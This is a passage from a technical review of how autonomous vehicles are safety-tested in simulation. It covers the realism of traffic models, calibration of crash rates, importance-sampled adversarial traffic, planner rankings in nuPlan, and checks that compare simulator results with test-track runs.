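The Hellinger distance is very insensitive to rare events. Suppose that gaps short enough to cause a crash make up one in a million real observations. Simulated traffic that never produces such gaps but is otherwise perfect has a distance of 0.0007, and traffic that produces them a hundred times too often has a distance of 0.006. Both would pass as excellent matches, but the first would make the vehicle under test look far too safe and the second would make it look far too dangerous.

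Even ordinary speeds are hard to reproduce over a long simulation. If simulated drivers' average acceleration is 0.01 m/s² too high and nothing corrects the error, they will be driving 6 m/s too fast after ten minutes. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, encountered this problem on a simulated three-lane highway. They took the probability of each manoeuvre from the Michigan recordings that Feng and colleagues also used, and compared the resulting traffic with traffic in SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator. The table gives Hellinger distances from the recorded driving.

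| Traffic model | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO with the IDM | 0.755 | 0.659 |
| SUMO with Wiedemann 99, another car-following model | 0.629 | 0.691 |
| Manoeuvre probabilities from recordings | 0.786 | 0.237 |
| The same probabilities after correction | 0.147 | 0.197 |

Even with settings fitted to the Michigan data, both SUMO models produced speeds and gaps that clustered in a narrow range. The uncorrected probabilities gave realistic gaps but the least realistic speeds. To correct them, the team treated a car's speed as a Markov chain, in which the next speed depends only on the current one. Over time, such a chain settles into a stationary distribution $\pi$ that satisfies $\pi^T\mathbf{P}=\pi^T$, where $\mathbf{P}$ holds the probabilities of moving from one speed to another. The program then searches for the smallest change to the acceleration probabilities that makes $\pi$ equal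 to the recorded speed distribution.

The corrected speeds match real speeds largely because the program fitted them. Lane changes are a better check because the correction did not adjust their probabilities. Simulated cars changed lanes once every 4.86 km, compared with once every 4.45 km in real highway driving.

### No crashes in one simulation, 276 in another

Yan's team then tested a vehicle driven by IDM and MOBIL in both kinds of traffic, with 5 × 10⁶ runs of 400 metres (about 1.2 million miles) in each. The vehicle never crashed in SUMO's IDM traffic, but it crashed 276 times in the corrected data-driven traffic. Because the driver was the same, the difference came entirely from the surrounding vehicles. Yan's team attributes the lack of crashes in SUMO to its design, which aims to avoid accidents.

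276 is not necessarily the right number. It amounts to a crash every 4,500 miles, about a hundred times the human rate of one per 479,000 miles. In the NDE of Feng and colleagues, a vehicle built from the same two formulas went 513,000 miles between crashes. Its settings may have differed, but a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that the details of the traffic model strongly affect the crash rate. The result of zero crashes rules out only rates above about one per 410,000 miles, so that vehicle could be about as safe as a human driver. The 2021 study checked speeds, gaps and lane changes against real driving, but not the crash rate.

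In states that the recordings did not cover, the data-driven background vehicles fell back on the IDM and MOBIL formulas. This is a weakness because recordings contain few examples of the moments just before a crash, so the formulas probably controlled the traffic at some of the moments that mattered most. All the background vehicles also drove alike, with no trucks and no mixture of cautious and aggressive drivers.

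### Calibrating driver errors to crash records

In their 2023 study, Yan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate drivers at the Ann Arbor roundabout. Imitation alone reproduced normal driving well but led to unrealistically frequent crashes, because the training data contained almost no dangerous situations and the network predicted them poorly. They added a program that detects imminent conflicts. A second network usually steers the vehicles to safety, but with a small probability the program lets the conflict happen. The team set that probability so that the crash rate and crash types matched the records. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the traffic had 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, compared with a real rate of 1.21 × 10⁻⁴.

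In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add mistakes to traffic that would otherwise hardly ever crash. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), built its traffic from the IDM and SUMO's lane-change model.

The mistakes are based on a study of crashes by human drivers, which attributed about 41 percent to recognition failures, 33 percent to bad decisions, 11 percent to poor control of the car and 7 percent to sleep. The simulation represents these mainly as inattention. At each time step, every vehicle has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in, a car running a red light or a conflict on a roundabout.

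The program then adjusts how often each error occurs. Let $A_{k,i}$ be the rate of crash type $k$ caused by error $i$ at its current frequency, and let $I_i$ be the factor by which the program changes that frequency. The predicted rate of each crash type is

$$\hat R_k=\sum_i A_{k,i}I_i$$

and the program chooses the factors that minimise the total difference from the real rates $R_k$:

$$\min_I\ \sum_k\left|\hat R_k-R_k\right|,\qquad 0.5<I_i<2$$

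Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the simulated traffic has 16 rear-end and 10 angle crashes per 10 million miles, while the real figures are 21 and 9. Simulated drivers who overlook the car ahead cause 12 of the rear-end crashes and 2 of the angle crashes. Those who overlook crossing traffic cause the other 4 rear-end and 8 angle crashes. If simulated drivers overlook the car ahead 1.5 times as often and crossing traffic 0.75 times as often, the formula predicts 18 + 3 = 21 rear-end crashes and 3 + 6 = 9 angle crashes, which matches the real figures.

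This assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors, which is reasonable if one driver's error is enough to cause a crash. If a crash happens only when two drivers overlook each other at the same moment, 1.5 times as many errors will cause about 2.25 times as many crashes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the relation is linear only for small changes. They therefore limit each adjustment to a factor between one half and two, then rerun the traffic and recalibrate until the crash statistics settle.

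*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the calibrated traffic had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in five years of Michigan records. Its crash types and locations also resembled those in Ann Arbor. Since the method adjusts the errors until these statistics agree, the match mainly shows that the calibration worked. A stronger test would calibrate the traffic on some years of records and compare it with the others. The group had no real data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at traffic lights, so its evidence has the opposite gap to that of the 2021 study.

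The crash rate depends on how often drivers make a dangerous error and how often the other driver fails to recover from it, so traffic can also have the right crash rate even if both of these are wrong. The two kinds of traffic below, which use made-up numbers, have the same crash rate among human drivers.

| | Frequent errors | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between dangerous errors | 1,000 | 10,000 |
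| Share that human drivers fail to avoid | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30 |
| Miles between human crashes | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Share that the vehicle under test fails to avoid | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Miles between its crashes | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The vehicle looks three times as dangerous as a human driver in one kind of traffic and more than three times as safe in the other. The two kinds of traffic look the same in crash records, but the one with frequent errors has about ten times as many near misses. The calibration by Liu's group does not include near misses. This omission hardly affects the conclusion about Autoware, an open-source driving system that crashed about a thousand times as often as human drivers in this traffic, but it could reverse the conclusion about a policy that is nearly as safe or slightly safer than a human driver.

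The group also uses the same calibrated human model as the surrogate when building its NADE. If the model is wrong about how people drive, the error will affect both the sampling and the traffic, and the weights can correct only the sampling.

Crash records also become sparse when a tester divides them by type. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, used data from SHRP2, the largest study of everyday driving in the United States. They took every serious crash they could identify but only a sample of ordinary driving, and after filtering they had 90 crashes and 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments. A count of 90 has a standard error of about 11 percent. If the crashes were split equally among five types, the standard error for each type would be about 24 percent.

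A tester with too little data from one place cannot easily add data from others, because crash rates can differ widely. The real crash rate at the Ann Arbor roundabout, which is among the highest in the state, is about 65 times the Michigan average that Liu's group used. Traffic calibrated to one would give a badly wrong crash rate for the other.

### Learning to rely on other drivers' caution

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may adapt to the traffic it trains in, unlike the vehicles under test discussed so far. In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) trained driving policies in a simulator built on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Some policies trained among vehicles that replayed their recorded paths, and others among vehicles that followed the same paths but used the IDM to control their speed. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy collided.

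| Trained among | Tested among IDM vehicles | Tested among replayed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed vehicles | 4.91 | 8.67 |
| IDM vehicles | 6.50 | 25.15 |

The driver trained among IDM vehicles collided 3.9 times as often when the surrounding vehicles no longer braked for it. Fu and colleagues think it overfitted to IDM traffic, because IDM vehicles stop to avoid collisions and the driver therefore had little need to learn to avoid them itself.

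Replayed vehicles are a harsh test because they will drive into a car that has left its recorded path, which probably explains why the other driver also did worse among them. The comparison between drivers is still informative, because they differ by more than 16 percentage points among replayed vehicles but by less than 2 among IDM vehicles. A tester who used only IDM traffic would conclude that they were about equally safe. Both drivers were simple baselines whose only reward was a penalty for colliding or leaving the road, so a more carefully trained policy may depend less on the traffic.

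*CaRL* (2025) describes one such policy, trained by reinforcement learning on 500 million samples in nuPlan. It scored 91.3 out of 100 among replayed vehicles and 90.6 among IDM vehicles. Planners trained by imitation did noticeably worse among IDM vehicles than among the replayed vehicles they had learned from.

### The same planners in different traffic

nuPlan's usual reactive traffic is simple. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), its IDM vehicles start at their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the centre of the lane. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react at all, because their behaviour is hard to model. The score covers progress, comfort and keeping clear of collisions, and it is zero for the whole scene if the vehicle under test causes a crash or leaves the drivable area.

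Two papers replace the IDM vehicles with learned ones. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, and *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) uses SMART, a network that predicts each vehicle's next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. Both test planners on Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes. Each cell in the table gives the score in IDM traffic followed by the score in learned traffic.

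| Driver | Type | Peng and colleagues | Hagedorn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | Replay | 68.80 → 85.85 | 69 → 64 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 → 57.49 | 62 → 55 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 → 67.33 | 76 → 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and imitation | 76.07 → 67.44 | 76 → 72 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 42.80 → 46.13 | 43 → 41 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 60.34 → 73.41 | 59 → 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 68.83 → 75.70 | 68 → 63 |

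PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that simulates several IDM-style paths along the lane and picks the best. In IDM traffic, it scored 6 points higher than Diffusion Planner, which learned from recordings. In the diffusion traffic, it scored 8 points lower than Diffusion Planner and also fell behind PlanTF, another learned planner. The scores in IDM traffic are nearly identical in the two studies, so the planners and scenes were probably much the same, yet PDM-Closed still scored higher than Diffusion Planner in SMART traffic.

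Peng and colleagues conclude that the rule-based planners had been exploiting the IDM's simple reactions. The reversal is less clear for safety than for the overall score. In the diffusion traffic, Diffusion Planner avoided a score of zero in 84.19 percent of the hard scenes and PDM-Closed in 80.88 percent, a difference of about nine scenes. The gap was much wider on a broader test, which required a planner to do reasonably well on every main measure, including comfort and efficiency. Diffusion Planner met that standard in 64.70 percent of the scenes and PDM-Closed in 46.69 percent.

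The choice of scenes may also have contributed. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that Test14-hard consists of the scenes from a larger set in which PDM-Closed scored lowest. Like any test fitted to one policy, it makes that policy look worse than the others. On a random selection of scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead in the diffusion traffic, by 90.62 to 88.46. But the selection does not explain why its score on the hard scenes fell when the traffic changed, because scenes picked for low scores would tend to produce higher ones under new conditions.

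Nearly every planner scored lower in SMART traffic. Hagedorn's team found that IDM vehicles had inflated the scores by leaving large gaps and yielding early. In some multi-lane scenes, however, planners did better among SMART vehicles, because an IDM vehicle reacts only to the car in front of it and ignores a neighbour trying to merge.

CaRL had trained among IDM vehicles, but it remained the best planner on the hard scenes in both kinds of traffic, scoring 85 with IDM and 82 with SMART. In a separate set of lane changes in dense traffic, its score dropped from 66 with IDM to 29 with SMART, which Hagedorn's team take as a sign that it is sensitive to its training traffic. The drop is weak evidence of overfitting, because there were only ten such scenes and PlanTF, which learned from recordings, also dropped from 74 to 42. Dense SMART traffic seems to have been harder for most planners, whatever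 traffic they had trained in.

### Whether learned traffic favours learned planners

A learned planner might do well in learned traffic only because both were trained on the same recordings. Diffusion Planner forecasts the other cars' paths along with its own. If the traffic model has learned the same driving patterns from the same data, those forecasts will be more accurate than they would be on a real road. The diffusion traffic and Diffusion Planner also use the same type of network.

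The SMART experiment helps test this objection because SMART was also trained on nuPlan recordings. If shared data were enough to favour the learned planners, their scores should have risen with SMART too. But the imitation planners lost 2.8 points on average in the hard scenes and 5.2 in nuPlan's standard, easier scenes. The rule-based planners lost more in the hard scenes (4.5 points) but less in the standard ones (2.0). Shared data may give the learned planners a small advantage, but it cannot by itself explain the reversal in nuPlan-R.

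A more likely cause is that the diffusion traffic stays close to the recordings. The diffusion model controls only the few vehicles that interact most with the vehicle under test, and the rest replay their recorded paths. The model also receives a goal for each vehicle it controls, presumably taken from the recording. This traffic therefore leaves room along the recorded human path, and a planner that imitates human drivers stays close to that path.

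The scores of the recorded human path support this explanation. The path is the same in every test, so any change in its score comes from the traffic. It gained 17 points in the diffusion traffic and lost 5 in SMART traffic. In nuPlan's standard scenes, Diffusion Planner scored 90 among replayed vehicles, 83 among IDM vehicles and 78 among SMART vehicles, so its gain in nuPlan-R could come from traffic that behaves somewhat more like replayed vehicles. This doesn't explain why PDM-Closed's score fell, since it scored 93 among both replayed and IDM vehicles.

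The human path was safe among the real drivers, so traffic that reproduces those drivers should give it a high score. SMART vehicles may instead make a different but plausible turn, which could lower the score because a replayed path cannot respond. Neither a high nor a low score establishes which traffic is more realistic.

The published realism checks do not settle the question either. Over eight seconds, SMART vehicles were on average 0.75 m from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 m for IDM vehicles. The diffusion traffic matched the recorded distribution of time to collision more closely than IDM traffic did, but Peng's team measured this only with Diffusion Planner as the vehicle under test. They did not check whether the traffic stays realistic around PDM-Closed, which drives differently. They also report that simulated vehicles collided with one another at a rate of 0.44 percent,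 close to the 0.40 percent in the recordings. Most of those recorded collisions are probably measurement errors, so matching their rate does not show that the simulated crash rate is realistic. Fu's team attribute a similar rate of 0.6 percent in Waymo's recordings to noise in the vehicles' measured outlines.

Two further experiments would separate the explanations. The first would test the planners against the versions of SMART that Hagedorn's team trained on Waymo recordings, since the team tested them only against the version trained on nuPlan. If the learned planners did relatively worse in Waymo-trained traffic, shared data would be the likely cause. In the second, Peng's team could let the diffusion model control every vehicle, with no recorded goals. If Diffusion Planner then lost its lead, the cause would be the traffic's closeness to the recordings. For now, some rankings are more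 reliable than others. Diffusion Planner beat PlanTF in all four sets of results in the table, while PDM-Closed beat Diffusion Planner in three of the four.

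## Checking the simulator against test track and road

Even with realistic traffic, a simulator can give the wrong crash rate if its car behaves differently from the real one. In the first section's example, where a braking car cuts in, a vehicle that brakes instantly must slow at about 4.8 m/s² to avoid contact. If its brakes take half a second to respond, the gap shrinks from 15 to 12 m and the closing speed rises from 5 to 7 m/s before it starts to slow, and it then needs about 6 m/s². A car that can brake at no more than 5.5 m/s² would therefore avoid contact in a simulator that leaves out the delay but crash on the road. The tester can't detect this error from the importance weights or the realism of the traffic, and so has to drive a real car.

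### Reproducing a simulated crash

The tester notes the starting conditions of a simulated case, such as the speed of the vehicle under test, its distance to the other road user and the moment that road user starts to move. On a closed track, the real car drives the same route until its speed and position match the simulated ones, and the test system then sets the other road user in motion. The tester then compares the recordings of the simulated and real runs. Both may show a crash, or they may differ in how close the car came to the other road user or when it began to brake.

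The other road user can be a dummy pedestrian or a soft dummy car on a low robotic platform that a real car can drive over without damage. The vehicle under test has to detect the dummy with its own sensors, so the run tests the whole system. But only a few such platforms can operate on a track at once.

Virtual traffic removes that limit. The real car drives on an otherwise empty track and continuously reports its position to a simulator. The simulator moves the background vehicles around it and sends their positions back to the car's software, which brakes or steers for vehicles that aren't there. The test uses the car's real computers, brakes and tyres, but any collision happens only in the simulator. However, the car's perception system can't detect the virtual vehicles unless they are also drawn into the camera images.

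The same test case can end differently from run to run, so the simulator and the track need the same number of runs per case and the same rule for what counts as a failure. Suppose a car crashes in a fifth of its runs of each case, both in the simulator and on the track. If the tester runs each case three times in simulation and counts any crash as a failure, 49 percent of the cases fail, compared with 20 percent if each is run once on the track. The simulator would seem to greatly overstate the risk of a crash, even though its crash rate per run matches the track's.

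### A pedestrian at a right turn

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared outcomes in simulation and on the track for one scenario. They ran the vehicle's complete driving software in the simulator, so they needed no surrogate. They used laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs to build a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy) of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California.

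In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates partway and walks on. The scenario varies in how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A search program simulated many combinations and scored each one against a formal safety requirement. A positive score means that the car met the requirement, and a larger score means a wider margin. The team then picked representative safe and unsafe cases and repeated them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

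Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Only 6.7 percent of the cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track, so the simulator is a good guide for choosing which cases to test on the track.

The percentages are probably imprecise because they could come from counts as small as 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. With those counts, a 95 percent confidence interval for the first percentage would run from about 31 to 86 percent.

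The percentages also don't show what share of the real failures the simulator would find. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 cases are unsafe in simulation. At these percentages, about 62 of them would be unsafe on the track, along with 60 of the 900 that looked safe, so the simulator would find about half of the real failures. If just 10 of the 1,000 were unsafe in simulation, it would find about 9 percent. This calculation may underestimate the simulator, because Fremont and colleagues did not pick their track cases at random. Safe cases close to the boundary with unsafe ones would fail on the track more often than typical safe cases.

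The car and the pedestrian followed similar paths in simulation and on the track, but the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian differed. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed, though by less, because the driving software does not always respond the same way. Some of the difference between simulator and track may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

Fremont and colleagues also criticise earlier work that used a surrogate built from human driving data, because such a model may miss the subtleties of driving software with learned components. Their own method avoids that problem but has to run the full software for every simulated case.

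### Training background vehicles for a track test

A NADE needs thousands of tests even for a favourable vehicle, which is practical in simulation but not on a track. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues cut the number of track tests to between one and two hundred by training a network to decide when a background vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*).

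The method keeps much of the earlier NADE. A criticality measure still picks the most dangerous background vehicle and its adversarial manoeuvre. The network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre, between 0.001 and 0.999. The vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their natural proportions. The 2021 NADE used a fixed natural share instead.

The main article does not name a surrogate. Its criticality measure approximates the chance of a crash within a short period, such as one second, and any such measure depends on an assumption about how the vehicle under test will respond. Training the network doesn't remove this dependence. If the measure does not flag a dangerous manoeuvre, that manoeuvre stays at or slightly below its natural frequency even after training.

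The training aims to make the crash-rate estimate less noisy. Let $q_\pi$ be the sampling distribution that the network produces and $q_b$ the distribution that generates the training runs. The noise depends on the average squared weight of the crashes, which can be rewritten as an average over the training runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\left[\mathbb{I}_F\left(\frac{p}{q_\pi}\right)^2\right]=\sum_x \mathbb{I}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)^2}{q_\pi(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{q_b}\left[\mathbb{I}_F\,\frac{p}{q_\pi}\,\frac{p}{q_b}\right]$$

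The reward for a training run is the negative of the quantity in the last bracket:

$$r(x)=-\,\mathbb{I}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q_\pi(x)}\,\frac{p(x)}{q_b(x)}$$

A run without a crash scores zero, and a run with a crash gets a penalty that grows with its weight. Since $p$ and $q_b$ are fixed, the network can reduce the penalty only by making that crash more likely under $q_\pi$.

This stops working if the network generates its own training runs, so that $q_b=q_\pi$, because the network can then also avoid the penalty by no longer producing the crash. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like success, but the finished environment underestimated the vehicle's true crash rate. Training had produced the two-region problem, in which the environment generates many crashes of one kind and misses others.

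The researchers solved this by keeping $q_b$ fixed, with a 1 percent probability of the adversarial manoeuvre at each critical moment. The environment then gave the same crash rate as natural traffic. But $q_b$ relies on the same criticality measure, so a crash that the measure misses would almost never appear in the training data.

"Dense" in the title refers to the data the network learns from. Most moments of driving contain no information about crashes, because no manoeuvre available to the background vehicles would change the danger. The training program discards those moments and links the remaining ones together. On a two-lane highway, it discarded 95.7 percent of 400-metre runs and 99.78 percent of the time steps. In a separate experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the vehicle under test and was rewarded for each crash. It learned to cause crashes with the dense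 method but made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The table gives the number of simulated tests needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3. The highway rows are for a simulated vehicle called AV-I, a name the 2021 study also used.

| Road and length of test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁴ | 2,100 |
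| Three-lane highway, 400 m | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁴ | 2,300 |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 × 10⁶ | 4.5 × 10³ | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1.8 × 10³ | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.91 × 10⁶ | 3.76 × 10³ | 2,370 |

A second vehicle, AV-II, drove in the same environment without retraining the background vehicles. The estimate was still accurate and took about a thousand times fewer tests than testing in natural traffic would. If AV-II was a learned driver, as it was in 2021, this is direct evidence that an adversary trained for one vehicle can speed up the evaluation of another.

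Feng and colleagues also found that crash types, impact speeds and near misses matched natural traffic after weighting. The crash comparison has limited precision because, at the published rate, the 234 million runs of natural traffic contained only about 37 crashes, compared with about 10,000 in the trained traffic. With so few, a crash type could be twice as common in one environment as in the other without the difference being detected.

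### A real car among virtual vehicles

In the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove a 4 km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and an urban route at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The team had trained the background vehicles in digital twins of both sites.

The car received the virtual vehicles as radio messages, in a format designed for communication between vehicles. The average delay was 33 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 25 m/s travels about 0.8 m. That distance is too small to matter in most encounters but could be the difference between a near miss and a collision. The team also drew the virtual vehicles into the front camera's view, but the driving software took their positions from the messages. OpenPlanner, a conventional planning algorithm, planned the route and path. The tests therefore included real steering, braking and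 computing delays, but did not include perception of other vehicles or a learned policy.

The crash rate estimate reached a relative half-width of 0.3 after about 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. To reach that precision so quickly, the tests must have included at least about 25 crashes on the highway loop and 24 at Mcity, even if all the crashes had equal weights. All of these crashes were with virtual vehicles.

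Feng and colleagues compare these numbers with 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic, a speed-up of more than 100,000 times. Nobody drove the tests in natural traffic, and for AV-I the corresponding figure is exactly what the formula from the crash-rate section gives. If the track figures come from the same formula, the car's estimated crash rates were about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per test on the highway and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ at Mcity.

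The article does not compare either track result with a simulated crash rate for the same car and software, so it does not show how closely simulation and track results agree. Its comparisons between trained and natural traffic were run entirely in simulation, so they check the importance weights but not the simulator's physics.

The team could make the missing comparison fairly simply by running the same version of Autoware in the two digital twins, with the same trained traffic, and comparing the results with those on the track. With about 25 track crashes, the raw crash rate has a standard error of about 18 percent, so the comparison could detect a large error in the simulated brakes but not a difference of 10 or 20 percent.

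Even perfect agreement would not show whether the traffic was realistic, because the same program controls the background vehicles in both settings. For the field tests, the team replaced its data-driven traffic with randomised versions of IDM and MOBIL, because the full model would still have needed around 10,000 loops of the track. The measured rates therefore apply to a real car in simplified traffic.

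### Autoware at Mcity

Liu and colleagues tested a later version of the software, Autoware.Universe, in their 2025 study. They wanted a procedure that an independent tester could apply without knowing the software's internals, and argued that no systematic programme of this kind existed. Their assessment has two parts, and both main results, 6 of 14 scenarios passed and 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, come from simulation.

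The scenario part, called the Driver Licensing Test, covers situations that account for 71.5 percent of crashes in the kind of urban driving studied. Each scenario contains dozens of cases with different levels of risk, which are based on the braking needed to avoid a collision and how often human drivers brake that hard. The other road user holds a constant speed and does not react. The program runs each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the scenario.

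Autoware.Universe passed six of 14 scenarios according to the study's table of results, though one passage gives eight. The six were car-following, its own left turns, pedestrians at a marked crossing, merging into a roundabout, vehicles stopped in the road and traffic lights. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, it crashed in all 51 cases. The published counts add up to 499 passes in 723 cases, or 69 percent, which is much higher than its pass rate by scenario. Neither rate measures how often it would crash in ordinary driving.

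Some of the failures would suit a track test. In one, a car turned left across Autoware's path and Autoware needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s². It began braking within a second but never exceeded 3 m/s². In another, a low-risk case by the study's rating, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 m ahead and Autoware braked late and at no more than 2.5 m/s². The weak braking could come from a limit in the software or from the simulated car. Repeating both cases with the real car and a dummy would show which of the two is the cause.

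The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, produced the crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity in a NADE, which took 936 hours of computing. The simulated traffic made human errors at rates calibrated to crash records. The surrogate was a model of human driving, so the test assumed that Autoware would respond to danger much as a person would. Autoware was also given the exact positions of all other road users rather than having to perceive them.

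The resulting rate, about a thousand times that of human drivers, excludes laps in which the simulation or the software behaved abnormally, for example when the car got stuck. But getting stuck can be a genuine fault. At a small roundabout, Autoware stopped permanently after planning a new path around an entering vehicle. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through, a limitation already listed in its manual. Both faults clearly belong to the software rather than the simulator. This evidence is useful because it doesn't require a test track, but it confirms only the causes of particular failures, not how often they occur.

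The two studies also show that a crash rate is hard to interpret without its test conditions. In 2023, the estimated rate for an Autoware vehicle at Mcity was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per test. If a test was roughly a mile long, the 2025 rate is about two thousand times higher. The studies used different software versions and traffic models, and probably different routes, but the published results do not show how much each difference contributed.

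The 2025 track tests were demonstrations. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 faced a left-turning dummy car and a dummy child crossing the road outside a crosswalk, using only its own sensors. It passed five cases of each, but ten passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. In simulation, Autoware had failed 21 of 57 cases and 26 of 33 cases in the same two scenarios. This difference is not evidence about the simulator's accuracy, because neither system was tested both in simulation and on the track.

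A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe then drove several laps among virtual vehicles, again receiving their exact positions. Liu and colleagues observed various crashes, which they describe as consistent with the simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the real car slowed down but did not avoid it. The study gives no crash rate for the track, so the agreement covers only the kinds of crash that can happen.

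### Agreement on cases, rankings and rates

A simulator can match the track results in most individual cases and still rank two policies in the wrong order. It can also give the right crash rate while predicting crashes in the wrong cases. In this made-up example, three policies each drive the same 100 cases in simulation and on a track.

| | Crashes in simulation | Crashes on the track | Crashes in both | Cases with the same outcome |
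|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6 | 4 | 4 | 98 |
| Policy B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 98 |
| Policy C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90 |

For A and B, the simulator is right in 98 percent of cases, but it ranks A as more dangerous when B is. For C, it gives exactly the right crash rate but predicts none of the real crashes, so a developer who used the simulated crashes to repair C would be working on the wrong problems.

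The pedestrian study by Fremont and colleagues provides evidence about individual cases. None of the three studies ran two competing driving systems both in simulation and on a track, so none tests whether the two settings rank systems the same way. None reports corresponding crash rates for the two settings either.

A simulator may rank policies correctly even when some errors distort its crash rates. If the simulated brakes are slightly too weak for every policy, all the policies will crash too often, but their order may stay the same. An error that favours one style of driving does more harm to the ranking. For example, too much sideways grip makes swerving look safer than it is, which gives a network that swerves an unfair advantage over one that brakes in its lane. Tests with a surrogate that never swerves would not reveal this error, because the surrogate's crashes do not depend on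 sideways grip. For the same reason, a simulator that reproduces one vehicle's track results may be wrong about another vehicle with different software, brakes or tyres.

Testing policies that work from camera images also requires comparing rendered images with real ones. *Challenger* made this comparison for its renderer and found that UniAD's collision rates on the two agreed well in ordinary scenes. This is weaker evidence about the adversarial scenes, for which no real images existed.

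Running the same cases in a second simulator costs less than hiring a track. A crash that occurs in only one simulator may depend on that simulator's physics, so it is a good choice for a track test. Agreement between the two simulators is less informative, since both may omit the same brake delay.

Crashes on public roads are too rare for a quick check of the simulator. If it predicts one crash per 500,000 miles, collecting the usual 30 takes about 15 million miles. Near misses can be checked sooner. If the simulator predicts 100 near misses for every crash, about 30 should occur in 150,000 miles. A large mismatch would show that the simulator, or its traffic, is wrong. Even if the counts match, the simulator could still be wrong about how often a near miss becomes a crash, which depends on the braking and steering that the track tests measure.
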